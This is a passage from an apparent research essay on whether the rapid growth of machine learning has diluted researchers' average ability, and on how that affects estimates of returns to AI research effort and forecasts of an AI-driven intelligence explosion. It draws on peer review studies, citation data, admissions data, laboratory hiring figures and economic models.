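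Conferences increasingly rely on new authors as reviewers. *Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026) describes how a major language conference required every eligible author to review in 2025, and predicts that this rule will lead to rushed and formulaic reviews. Many reviewers are also still in training. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) surveyed 2,385 people and found that 79% had been both authors and reviewers at top conferences, and that about half of the academics were doctoral students.

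Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?*, tested whether the quality of reviews had fallen. They took up to 1,000 reviews for each year from ICLR, NeurIPS and a reviewing system for language processing papers. They scored each review on its length, the number of separate points, requests for changes and references to specific parts of the paper. Language models also rated how useful and specific the comments were. Neither the median score nor the scores of the worst 10% of reviews declined consistently.

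The scores agreed fairly well with human ratings (correlations between 0.5 and 0.8). But a long and specific review can still be wrong about whether a proof works, and language models make such reviews easy to write. Their use might explain why scores rose slightly at both ICLR and NeurIPS in 2025, but it cannot explain why ICLR scores did not fall before 2022. The ICLR results are more reliable than those from the other two sources, where most of the reviews concern accepted papers and some were public only because authors or reviewers had agreed to release them.

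Kuznetsov and colleagues suggest why researchers might believe reviewing has got worse. If 5% of reviews are bad, a conference that grows from 3,000 reviews to 60,000 will produce 3,000 bad ones instead of 150. Many more people will have a bad review to complain about, even though each author's risk of getting one is the same.

Evidence from outside machine learning also casts doubt on the idea that junior reviewers do worse. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (2026) finds that reviews of applications to use a large radio telescope received similar ratings whether they were written by students and postdoctoral researchers or by senior astronomers. *Blended PC Peer Review Model* (2025) reports that authors at a software engineering conference rated 70% of 43 reviews by junior reviewers as good or better, a slightly higher share than for regular reviewers. However, the ratings of the telescope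 reviews hardly depended on whether the reviewer knew the subject. Recipients may be unable to tell when a reviewer has missed something important.

### How large fields keep citing the same papers

A field's size may also slow its progress directly. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argue that when a field publishes a very large number of papers, new ideas have more difficulty becoming established. Readers who cannot keep up judge new work by its relation to papers they already know, which encourages authors to write similar papers. Readers also divide their attention among promising ideas, so few of these ideas spread through the whole field.

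They tested this on 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of the citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000. The next table gives their estimates across all subjects.

| Papers published in the field that year | Correlation between the rankings of the 50 most-cited papers in successive years | Share of new papers that disrupt earlier work |
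|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 49% |
| 100,000 | 0.74 | 13% |

A paper counts as disruptive if later authors tend to cite it without also citing the work it built on. Papers in large fields seldom build up citations gradually. A paper that eventually joined the most-cited 0.1% typically took less than a year to get there in the largest fields, compared with nine years in small ones.

Fields usually grow as they age, so a settled set of central papers might reflect a field's age rather than its size. Chu and Evans allowed for this in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* by comparing each subject with itself and adjusting for the year. A tenfold increase in papers then raised the correlation between successive rankings by 0.09. The unadjusted figures in the table imply an increase of about 0.25, so the adjustments remove well over half of the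 relationship, though some effect of size remains.

They also tested whether newcomers were responsible. In electrical engineering, the same authors cited the most-cited papers more often when the field was larger. The field's size when an article appeared mattered 16 to 30 times as much as its size when the author entered. People who had trained when the field was small also cited the most-cited papers more as it grew, which would not happen if weaker recruits were the cause.

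It is less certain that machine learning behaves this way. Artificial intelligence was one of the ten largest subjects that Chu and Evans examined, but their data end in 2014, before most of the boom. The shift to deep learning that Bao and colleagues describe replaced many of the field's central methods while the field was growing quickly. *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (2024) finds that AI papers have come to cite newer work, unlike papers in most other fields. Recent central papers can still attract most of the attention, but they have had little time to become entrenched.

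A paper can also be heavily cited because it describes a useful tool. Physics Today's *It's all too much* (2021) considered this explanation and rejected it for physics, because the most-cited papers in a leading applied physics journal do not describe methods. The explanation is harder to dismiss in machine learning, where thousands of authors cite the Adam paper because they used Adam. Using it need not prevent them from having new ideas.

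A field's size may do more direct harm through duplicated effort. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) argue in *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* that because researchers seldom publish failures, others spend time and computing power repeating them. They don't estimate how much this wastes. Duplication and overloaded readers both lower λ rather than average ability, so more selective recruitment would help only by reducing the number of people working on the same things.

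## Where boom-era entrants come from and how they are chosen

Because publication records only cover people already in the field, admissions and hiring figures give a better idea of whether getting in has become easier or harder. The answer may differ between researchers in general and the staff of leading companies, so it helps to separate these groups first.

### Three populations

Discussions of AI talent often confuse three groups of very different sizes. The largest is everyone who publishes on AI. Li and colleagues counted about 309,000 people who posted computer science papers on arXiv in 2025, though not all of them work on AI. A smaller group is people who can do machine learning research, whether or not they publish. The smallest is the research staff of a few leading laboratories, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

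The field has no agreed boundaries. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) reports that a workshop of more than 150 experts struggled to define AI and to decide who counts as an AI practitioner.

A count of technical talent can change by a factor of thousands depending on the definition. *How much technical talent is there?* (Schons, Bermejo and colleagues, 2026) covers 403 consultancies that offer machine learning services and have about 3,269,000 employees in total. It estimates from LinkedIn profiles that 1,121 of these employees (80% confidence interval 252 to 3,165), or about one in 2,900, are capable of machine learning research. The search detected no such people at 126 of the firms.

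Even this estimate is fragile, because such people are so rare. On profiles that two people had rated by hand, the method correctly identified 79% of the capable researchers and wrongly flagged 7.4% of everyone else. Applied to three million employees, it would produce about 242,000 false alarms and fewer than 900 correct identifications. Schons and colleagues correct for this with a statistical model, but the result depends heavily on how common they assume capable people are. When they applied assumptions suited to consultancies to Anthropic, which had about 2,000 employees, they estimated nine researchers, a figure they call implausibly low.

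They also gave eight organisations a three-day trial, in which each had to extend existing code with a method for removing knowledge from a language model. Five earned at least a conditional recommendation, and three of those scored above 90%. However, even very competent firms preferred to have an outside researcher set the direction. "Capable of research" here seems to mean able to carry out a difficult project, which requires less than choosing a good one.

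Stricter definitions give much smaller numbers. A headhunter quoted in Wallstreetcn's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* estimates that only about 200 people in China can lead large-scale pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model.

### Doctoral admissions

The best admissions figures come from the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, an annual survey of North American computing departments. Its admissions table covers the 63 departments and schools that reported every year from 2020 to 2025.

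| | Earlier figure | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| International applications for computing doctorates | 15,469 (2022) | 29,071 | +88% |
| Domestic applications for computing doctorates | 4,444 (2022) | 6,419 | +44% |
| New computer science doctoral students | 1,714 (2021) | 1,446 | −16% |
| Computer science doctorates awarded | 897 (2020) | 1,351 | +51% |

Applications per new student rose from about 12 in 2022 to about 25 in 2025. Some or all of this rise may come from people applying to more departments, rather than from more people wanting each place. Job seekers in general have also been applying to more jobs. *For every 10 jobs, there are 2,539 applicants* (Royle, 2026) reports that applications per recruiter have risen by 412%.

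The number of places is better evidence. These departments enrolled only 18% more new computer science doctoral students in 2025 than in 2020, so they did not need to lower their standards to fill many new places, as Danish universities may have done. Doctoral admission in North America has probably not become looser, unless the best candidates have stopped applying. High pay in industry gives some of them good reason to stop. Wallstreetcn describes a Chinese graduate student who earns 5,000 yuan (about $700) a day as an intern and whose manager has promised 3 million yuan a year after graduation.

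An 18% increase also can't explain much of the 25-fold growth in ICLR authors, although that growth began earlier, in 2017. Some of the additional authors must have come from other countries or other subjects, and some from elsewhere in computing. According to Inside Higher Ed, 28% of new computing doctorates in an earlier Taulbee survey were in AI or machine learning, and these were still the largest specialty in 2025. If a student chooses machine learning instead of databases, the field grows without any change in admission standards. The average ability of its researchers may rise or fall, depending on who switches.

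Master's degrees are another route into the field. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* found that the number of people completing a master's degree in AI in the United States nearly doubled between 2022 and 2023. Master's programmes are usually easier to enter than doctoral ones, so a field that recruits more of its researchers this way could become less selective even if doctoral admissions stay just as strict.

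More recently, both places and applications have fallen. The Association of American Universities reports that doctoral admissions across all subjects fell by 15% in autumn 2026 at 55 leading universities. International applications fell by 21%, while domestic ones rose by 3%. In 2025, 77% of applications for computing doctorates came from abroad. If computing followed the general pattern in 2026, its applications fell by about 15.5%, close to the 15% fall in places, and competition stayed about as strong as before. Average ability could still fall, because the students deterred by expected visa problems are not necessarily the weakest applicants.

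Changes in doctoral admissions take years to reach employers. The Computing Research Association attributes the record number of doctorates in 2025 to the large intakes of 2020–2022, and expects the recent fall in admissions to reduce the number of new doctorates in the early 2030s.

### Pay and hiring at the leading laboratories

Pay at the leading laboratories is very high. In *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, Hale (2026) puts the company's staff costs above $100,000 per person per month. This average covers all employees, many of whom do no research. Epoch AI studied job advertisements and found that OpenAI and Anthropic both advertise more jobs in sales and related work than in any other category.

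In China, an algorithm researcher at a large company told Wallstreetcn that the minimum pay an ordinary researcher would accept had risen within a year from just over 1 million yuan to just over 2 million. Demand has probably grown faster than the supply of people companies consider good enough, since ordinary researchers can't have become twice as able in a year. Companies can respond by paying more, accepting weaker candidates or leaving posts empty, but salary figures show only the increase in pay.

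Very high pay may also reflect the job more than the person in it. The Chinese business writer 宁 (2026) argues in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* that companies set their offers by how much they would lose if a rival hired the person instead. A failed training run can waste tens of millions of yuan, so someone only slightly better at avoiding failures can be worth a great deal. If the bottleneck moves to another kind of work, the premium moves too, even though the person is as able as before. On this view, rising pay is weak evidence of any change in average ability.

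Laboratories hire many of their researchers from one another. According to figures 宁 cites, Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reports that nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's main AI team in a year and that about 30 of them joined Tencent. A laboratory can improve its staff this way only by weakening another's. Fortune (2025), for example, reported that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse. The laboratories as a group can grow only by recruiting outsiders.

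宁 also reports that Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150% in a year and that its researchers have a median tenure of 0.8 years. Growth at that rate would give a median of about 0.76 years even if nobody left, so the short tenure does not mean that people leave quickly.

Direct evidence on hiring standards is lacking. No leading laboratory appears to have published the most useful kind, the scores of successive recruits on the same interview tasks. Some laboratories use long trials. In *AI Engineering Hiring Trends 2026*, the newsletter writer dataexec1 describes a six-month OpenAI residency that pays $18,333 a month and is meant for people changing careers from fields such as physics, mathematics and neuroscience. Six months of work should reveal much more about research ability than an interview, so a laboratory could recruit from unfamiliar backgrounds this way without lowering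 its standards.

### How the field and the laboratories can diverge

Average ability can fall across the field while staying the same at the leading laboratories, or the reverse. In the invented example below, some researchers are strong and the laboratories hire as many of them as they can.

| | Researchers in the field | Strong researchers | Laboratory staff | Strong share of the field | Highest possible strong share in the laboratories |
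|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 10% | 100% |
| Field grows quickly, laboratories more slowly | 50,000 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 4% | 100% |
| Laboratories grow faster than the supply of strong researchers | 20,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 10% | 50% |

In the second row, most newcomers are weak, but there are still enough strong researchers for every laboratory post. Anyone who judged the laboratories by the average conference author would greatly underestimate their staff.

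In the third row, the field is as good on average as it was at the start, but the laboratories have run out of strong candidates. Universities and other employers had 500 strong researchers among 9,500 at the start and now have none among 16,000. A university department might conclude from its own experience that the whole field had declined, when the strong researchers had moved to the laboratories.

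It is hard to tell which row is closer to the present. Anthropic's growth of 150% is far above the 16% rise in computer science doctorates between 2024 and 2025. If a laboratory grew by 150% while recruiting strictly from the top of a pool that grew by 16%, and ability followed a Pareto distribution with α = 2, the average ability of its researchers would fall by about 32%. This estimate is probably much too pessimistic for Anthropic, which can also hire established researchers from its rivals, but those rivals then have to replace them.

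### Why people joined an earlier boom

Newcomers may also differ from established researchers in their motives. The best evidence comes from an earlier boom in neural networks, the method behind modern machine learning. Interest in them had collapsed by the end of the 1960s. Perhaps a few hundred people worldwide worked on them in the early 1970s, and that number grew to several thousand over the 1980s. The Scientist's *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts* reports that some doctoral programmes had to turn students away, so entry was still selective despite the rapid growth.

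*International survey of the neural network research community* (Rappa and Debackere, 1990) asked about 700 neural network researchers why they had joined the field. Rappa and Debackere later called those who joined before the boom "bootleggers" and those who joined during it "bandwagoners". *The Role of Students in Pioneering New Fields of Science and Technology* (Rappa and Debackere, 1991) gives the fullest account of the method. Rappa and Debackere mailed questionnaires to researchers in 35 countries who had published on neural networks in 1988 or 1989, and 720 of the 1,875 who presumably received one replied. They classed the earliest quarter of entrants as pioneers.

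Rappa and Debackere asked neural network researchers to rate their reasons for entering the field on a scale from 1 to 7. Pioneers gave more weight than later entrants to the intellectual appeal of neural networks, and less to funding, recognition, the opinions of leading researchers and other people's success. They also planned to stay in the field for more than ten years, while later entrants planned to stay for two to five. These differences remained among people of similar age and experience.

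Selective attrition may explain part of the contrast. Early entrants who cared mainly about money or recognition had probably left before 1988, while later entrants of the same kind had not had time to leave. Rappa and Debackere also acknowledge that people were recalling decisions they had made years before. Funding is unlikely to have attracted the pioneers, because there was so little of it.

The survey did not measure research quality. Its closest proxy was university rank, based on how often other researchers cited each university's work. People who joined the field as students before the boom were more likely to be at highly ranked American universities than those who did so during it. This is weak evidence that the average quality of students fell. But among people who joined during the boom, those who already had their highest degree were more likely to have earned it at a highly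 ranked university than those who joined as students. The boom may therefore have attracted weaker students and stronger established scientists.

Persistence is not a reliable sign of ability either. Bao and colleagues note that persistence generally reduced established researchers' impact after AlexNet's success in 2012, even though people often celebrate that success as a victory for scientists who kept to their convictions. The neural network pioneers are famous because their subject eventually succeeded, and equally stubborn researchers in failed subjects are easy to forget.

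The difference in commitment would matter more if the current boom ended. If later entrants again planned to stay only a few years, many of them would leave, and headcount could fall sharply. Research effort would fall by less if those who left were also less able, but the survey gives little reason to assume that.

### What other fields lose

When machine learning draws researchers from other subjects, those subjects lose some of them. Going by Li and colleagues' percentages, about 2,100 people from physics and astronomy and 800 from mathematics posted a first computer science paper in 2024, though posting one paper does not mean they left their old subject.

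Falling recruitment in physics is a poor measure of the field's loss to AI. The American Institute of Physics found that more than 60% of American doctoral programmes in physics and astronomy received fewer international applications for autumn 2026 than a year earlier, while applications from American students showed no such general decline. The institute attributes the changes in graduate admissions mainly to uncertainty about funding and immigration. If AI were the main cause, applications from American students would probably have fallen too.

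How much a field loses depends on who replaces the people who leave. Suppose a physicist who produces 10 units of research a year moves to machine learning and produces 6 there. If the next candidate for the physics post would produce 8, physics loses 2 units and machine learning gains 6. If the department leaves the post empty, physics loses all 10, and research overall loses 4 (counting a unit as equally valuable in both fields). Good replacements are easier to find where many qualified people compete for few posts, as in much of academic science, but harder to find for the very best researchers, whom AI companies have the strongest reason to recruit.

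Computing loses teachers when professors move to companies. Participants at the workshop described by Mishra and colleagues heard that American AI professors had been moving to industry at an exponentially growing rate since 2010. In 2025, 90% of the departments in the Taulbee survey lost at least one faculty member, though this includes retirements and moves to other universities. A professor who joins a company laboratory may do more research there but no longer trains doctoral students, so companies gain staff now but somewhat reduce the number of researchers they can hire later.

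There is less evidence that new PhDs are increasingly choosing industry over universities. Pay in AI has risen sharply since 2020, but the split between the two was about the same in 2025 as in 2020. The share who took jobs in industry was 60.4% in 2020 and 61.4% in 2025, after a dip to 54.8% in 2024.

Part of machine learning's growth is effort that would otherwise have gone into physics, mathematics or university teaching. This matters for claims about science as a whole, but not for an estimate of research effort in machine learning alone.

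## Estimates of the returns to AI research effort

Economists measure research effort in machine learning mainly to find out how much progress it produces. The number they want is r, the returns to research effort. If efficiency and input have both grown at steady rates, there is a shortcut:

r = growth of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth of research input

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability. If efficiency triples in a year, a training run that needed 3,000 chips now needs 1,000. Each growth rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple, so tripling counts as 1.10 and doubling as 0.69. If efficiency triples every year while research input doubles, r is about 1.58.

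### Why r = 1 matters

Suppose that AI systems take over all the research at an AI company whose stock of chips stays the same. When its software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers of equal ability. Effective research input, Z, then rises in proportion to efficiency, A. Substituting this into the idea production function gives

growth of A = constant × A^(λ + φ − 1)

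If the exponent is positive, meaning that λ is greater than 1 − φ and r is greater than 1, the growth rate rises with efficiency and progress accelerates. At r = 1, progress continues at a steady rate. Below 1, it slows down because the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the AI workforce. With λ equal to 1, each doubling of efficiency takes 13% less time than the one before if r is 1.25, and 19% more if r is 0.8.

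Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concluded that such feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, agree that this is possible but add that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. They also note that existing estimates of r for AI are mostly based on training efficiency, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently a trained model runs.

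Quality dilution matters here because copies of an AI model are equally able, so running more of them does not lower their average quality. Predicting the effect of adding copies therefore requires an estimate of the return to research effort of constant quality. Past data on human researchers can provide that estimate only if the researchers' average ability stayed the same or the measure of research input adjusts for the change.

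### Counting authors and papers

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho had their best data for Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They measured research input by the number of tests that the project's testing platform completed each day. They fitted the full equation to 255 measurements of the program's efficiency between 2013 and 2024, and estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so the shortcut of dividing the first rate by the second puts r at about 2.4, nearly three times their estimate.

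The chess estimate does not adjust for researcher quality, even though it does not count researchers. If the programmers had started proposing worse changes, each test would have produced less progress and the estimate of r would have been lower.

For four other kinds of software, they used the OpenAlex database to count the people who had published on each. A leading researcher and a student with a single paper each counted as one, so these estimates do not adjust for quality either.

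| Software | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers (which test whether a logical formula can be true) | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimization) | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

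The intervals are wide because Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress for each subject. They started with very loose assumptions about r, allowing values from about 0.03 to 37, and used each subject's average to narrow the range.

The estimates also depend on how narrowly the field is defined. Erdil and colleagues explain that the number of people working on the best chess programs can grow much faster than the number working on game-playing programs in general, because the chess group starts out smaller. Defining a young field narrowly therefore tends to give faster input growth and a lower estimate of r.

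Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, say they measure research input by the number of papers instead. They reason that more productive researchers publish more, so counting papers partly accounts for differences between researchers. Chan and colleagues, however, describe the same input as a count of unique authors. Ho and Whitfill estimate returns of 1.89 for language models, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21.

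In practice, counting papers instead of authors corrects very little for dilution. At the ICLR conference, authors and submissions have grown at almost the same rate, so switching from one count to the other would change r by less than 2%. Counting papers would correct for dilution only if weaker researchers wrote fewer of them, and publication records provide little evidence that they do.

### Weighting researchers by their records

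*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) makes the most serious attempt to adjust for researcher quality. It examines how much of the progress in computer vision came from computing power and how much from scientists, using 151 models published between 2012 and 2021 and estimates of the "human capital" of the team behind each one.

To do this, they trained a neural network on 49,251 machine learning papers. For each paper, the network compressed the authors' earlier publications and citations, along with the research grants and rankings of their institutions, into a single number. It then used that number and the publication date to predict how many citations the paper would receive and how prestigious its journal or conference would be. A team therefore counts for more if its record resembles those of earlier teams whose papers did well.

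For papers outside the network's training data, its scores explained more than 55% of the variation in these outcomes, four to five times as much as common measures such as total citations. The scores also predicted outcomes for authors with at most two previous publications, for whom most other measures predict almost nothing. This is useful in a young field, where many researchers have published very little.

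Besiroglu and colleagues found that 1% more human capital was associated with 0.28–0.30% faster progress, and 1% more computing power with 0.15–0.18% faster progress. These estimates measure how progress responds to each input at a given time. They don't give r, because the regressions don't separately estimate φ, the effect of earlier ideas on finding new ones.

The scores also cannot measure how far average ability has fallen. Human capital has no natural unit, as Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge, so a team that scores twice as high is not necessarily twice as good. The network can also use the publication date to account for a general rise or fall in citations, which might hide a decline from one entry cohort to the next. A student at a famous university may get a higher score than an equally able student elsewhere.

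### Staff and computing power at the laboratories

More recent estimates use the inputs of the leading AI companies, such as staff. According to Ho and Whitfill, OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites about 2.4-fold a year for AI laboratories in general, with a range of 1.9-fold to 3.2-fold.

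These figures cover all employees. If sales staff have increased faster than researchers, the figures overstate the growth of research input and make the estimate of r too low. The overstatement may not be large for Anthropic, whose research staff reportedly grew by about 150% in a year, as the previous section described.

Tadepalli uses headcount as the only research input and does not adjust for researchers' quality. In that study, efficiency grows by 0.92 a year in natural logarithms (about 2.5-fold) and headcount by 0.86, so r is 1.07. The 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52, and r exceeds 1 in 56% of the simulations. Unlike most other estimates, this one is based mainly on the computing power needed to run a model, though it also draws on three estimates of training efficiency.

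*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* combines staff with computing power. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give each input a weight equal to its share of research spending:

growth of input = staff share × growth of staff + computing share × growth of computing

They justify the weights by assuming that companies spend their budgets efficiently. If another dollar bought more research when spent on chips than on staff, a company would move money to chips until the difference disappeared. The weight on staff then equals staff's share of spending, so if staff take a third of the budget, a 1% increase in staff raises research input by a third of a per cent.

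Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency, staff and computing power for experiments all triple every year, which makes r equal to 1 whatever the shares of spending on staff and computing power. The result is very rough, since their sources put staff growth between twofold and threefold a year. If staff only doubled each year and made up a third of spending, r would be 1.14. They leave out the computing power companies use to run AI systems as researchers, because they lack data on that spending and it was probably small until recently.

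With r at 1, they estimate that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would need to raise research productivity by about 15% for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips, even before AI does all the research. The index combines many AI benchmarks. From Anthropic engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them, they calculate a gain of about 9% per point, which they think is probably too high. A higher r lowers the required gain in proportion, so 9% would be enough if r were about 1.7.

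This calculation also counts every employee equally. Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish staff numbers by seniority and to count researchers separately from engineers. Those figures would allow a better weighting, but they would not show whether this year's junior researchers are as good as those of five years ago.

Another suggested measure of input is the growth of total research spending minus the growth of input prices. But if the price index followed average pay, this measure would miss a fall in average ability, as dividing by wages did in the first section. To avoid this, a laboratory would need to record what it pays for the same quality of work each year.

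### Correcting r for a fall in average ability

Chan and colleagues warn that imperfect measures of labour could bias estimates of r "in either direction". For example, if people outside the chosen field contribute to its progress but their numbers grow more slowly than those inside it, measured labour grows faster than actual labour, and the estimate of r is too low. Ho and Whitfill suspect that this bias affects laboratory-based estimates, which exclude academic research.

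If researchers' average ability fell as the field grew, headcount overstates the growth of research input, so estimates based on it understate the return to effort of constant quality. Ekerdt and Wu use the same reasoning to correct φ for the whole economy.

If, for example, efficiency triples every year while staff grow 2.5-fold and average ability falls by 20%, effective labour doubles each year (2.5 × 0.8 = 2). With labour as the only input, r is ln 3 ÷ ln 2.5, or about 1.20, before correcting for the fall in ability, and ln 3 ÷ ln 2, or about 1.58, after.

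If labour makes up one third of research input, and computing power makes up the rest and grows fourfold a year, the logarithm of input grows by 1.23 before the correction and 1.16 after it. As a result, r rises only from about 0.89 to 0.95. The next table gives the results for other shares.

| Labour's share of research input | r with constant ability | r with ability falling 20% a year | Increase |
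|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.20 | 1.58 | 32% |
| 67% | 1.02 | 1.19 | 16% |
| 33% | 0.89 | 0.95 | 6% |
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.83 | 2% |

Hiring weaker researchers does not make computing power less effective, so dilution affects only labour's share of the research input. That share has probably shrunk. Results from Besiroglu and colleagues imply that computing power had about 35% of the combined weight in computer vision between 2012 and 2021, while Ho and Whitfill estimate that it accounts for 59% to 75% of OpenAI's research spending.

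A 20% annual fall is also a severe assumption, since it would halve average ability in about three years. By Ekerdt and Wu's estimate, the average ability of American researchers took nearly six decades to fall that much. Their model implies a dilution rate, δ, of 0.07 for graduates' choice of research, which would mean a fall of about 6% a year at this rate of hiring. In the illustration, r would then rise from 1.20 to 1.29 with labour alone, or from 0.89 to 0.91 with labour at one third. In the second case, average ability would have to fall by about a third every year to raise r to 1.

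The correction looks more important in a study that counts only people. If δ is constant, the correction divides r by 1 − δ. Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 would rise to 1.15 if δ were 0.07 and to 1.34 if δ were 0.2. If the simulated values of r roughly follow a lognormal distribution, the share above 1 would rise from 56% to about 62% in the first case and 75% in the second. The effect may be smaller than this, because the study leaves out the computing power that laboratories use for experiments.

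These corrections also assume that enough additional researchers can make up for any shortage of ability. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Chan and colleagues also doubt that many mediocre researchers can replace one genius. If progress depends on a few tasks that only exceptional people can do, recruiting weaker researchers adds less than their average ability suggests, and the correction for dilution is too small.

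### Biases that make r too high

Ignoring the growth of computing power can easily distort an estimate more than ignoring dilution. When labour is the only input in an estimate, the contribution of additional chips is attributed to researchers. In the illustration with labour at one third, r for all inputs together is 0.89, so the return to increasing labour alone is a third of that, or about 0.30. An estimate based only on labour gives 1.20, four times as high. Correcting the 0.30 for dilution raises it only to 0.32.

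The r = 1 threshold applies if all research input rises in proportion to efficiency. If AI increases the supply of researchers but the computing power for experiments stays fixed, only the labour part of the input grows. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this would cut their estimates of r by about two thirds, putting all of them below 1. Their estimate for language models, for example, would fall from 1.89 to about 0.63.

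The size of that reduction depends on how well researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive. If researchers can do little without more chips, changes in their number or average ability will have little effect on progress. If they can learn enough from small experiments, or find improvements without experiments, their ability matters more.

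Computing power can also inflate measured efficiency. Some improvements, including the transformer (the design behind most language models), work much better in large training runs, so part of the apparent progress in software may have been possible only because companies built larger models. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the efficiency of initial training grew 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If research input tripled every year, the first figure would give an r of 0.83 and the second 0.37.

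Other estimates of efficiency growth are much higher. Cunningham and colleagues cite one of tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model, which would make r about 2.1 with the same input. Any plausible correction for dilution at the laboratories is small compared with the gap between these estimates. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether AI progress could become self-sustaining, while knowing the growth of research input would remove 11%.

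The average ability of researchers may also have risen, if high pay at the leading laboratories attracted more able people. If it rose by 10% a year in the illustration, r would fall from 1.20 to 1.09 with labour as the only input, and from 0.89 to 0.87 with labour at one third.

AI tools can have the same effect on r even if the researchers themselves don't change. If programmers get twice as much done with an AI assistant, headcount understates the growth of research input. This probably had little effect on estimates for years before 2025, but it will matter more in later data. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

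The right correction may therefore differ between studies. Average ability could have fallen among the thousands of authors Erdil and colleagues counted and risen among the staff of a few well-paid laboratories. These changes in ability would bias author-based estimates of r downward and staff-based estimates upward.

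## Forecasts of AI progress built on researcher counts

A forecaster who ignores quality dilution can still predict AI progress correctly. Measuring research input by headcount makes the estimate of r too low, but it also overstates future growth in research input, and these errors can cancel.

### When the errors cancel

Suppose that efficiency and headcount have both grown steadily and that the dilution rate, δ, has not changed. Effective input has then grown at (1 − δ) times the rate of headcount, so

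headcount-based r = growth of A ÷ growth of L = (1 − δ) × true r

To make a forecast, the analyst multiplies this r by the expected growth of headcount:

predicted growth of A = (1 − δ) × true r × future growth of L = true r × future growth of Z

An r estimated from headcount gives the right forecast as long as δ stays the same. If the true r is 1.5 and δ is 0.2, the analyst estimates an r of 1.2. When headcount grows by 50% a year, effective input grows by 40%. Multiplying headcount growth by 1.2 gives 60%, as does multiplying effective input growth by 1.5. A forecaster who expects recruitment to continue as before therefore doesn't need to know δ.

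If headcount growth changes, the forecast's accuracy also depends on the choice of exponents. With a constant δ, the flow of ideas depends on headcount to the power λ(1 − δ). An analyst who estimates that power from the data correctly forecasts both the eventual rate of progress and the path to it. If the analyst instead assumes that λ is 1, they have to lower φ to fit the data. The eventual rate is still right, but the forecast shows progress slowing too quickly when hiring slows.

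### When hiring slows or the field shrinks

The errors can still cancel when hiring slows, because average ability then falls more slowly too. They no longer cancel if the pool of potential researchers keeps growing. The fall in average ability depends on how much faster the field grows than the pool, so it stops once the field grows no faster.

Suppose headcount has grown by 30% a year and the pool by 5%. If average ability falls by 0.4% for each 1% by which headcount outgrows the pool, ability has fallen by 10% a year and effective input has grown by 20%. If efficiency has grown by 40% a year, the true r is 2 (40/20), while the headcount-based r is 1.33 (40/30). When headcount growth slows to 5%, ability stops falling and progress eventually settles at 10% a year, compared with a headcount-based forecast of 6.7%. Ekerdt and Wu's correction to predictions of long-run American growth works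 the same way, since they expect researchers' share of the workforce to stabilise.

If a field shrinks, the loss of effective input depends on who leaves. With a δ of 0.4, halving a field by removing its least able members reduces effective input to 66% of its old level. A forecast that treats research output as proportional to headcount would predict a fall to 50%. A forecast that uses an estimated power of 0.6 for headcount would correctly predict 66%. But if people left for reasons unrelated to ability, effective input would fall by half, and the second forecast would be too high.

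The evidence on American researchers is closer to the second possibility. Those who left research between Ekerdt and Wu's surveys had earned about 8% less than those who stayed. If half of a field left and the leavers were also 8% less able, effective input would fall to 52% of its earlier level. A collapse in machine learning might be different, but forecasters have little reason to expect that it would remove only people who contribute almost nothing.

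### When the new researchers are AI systems

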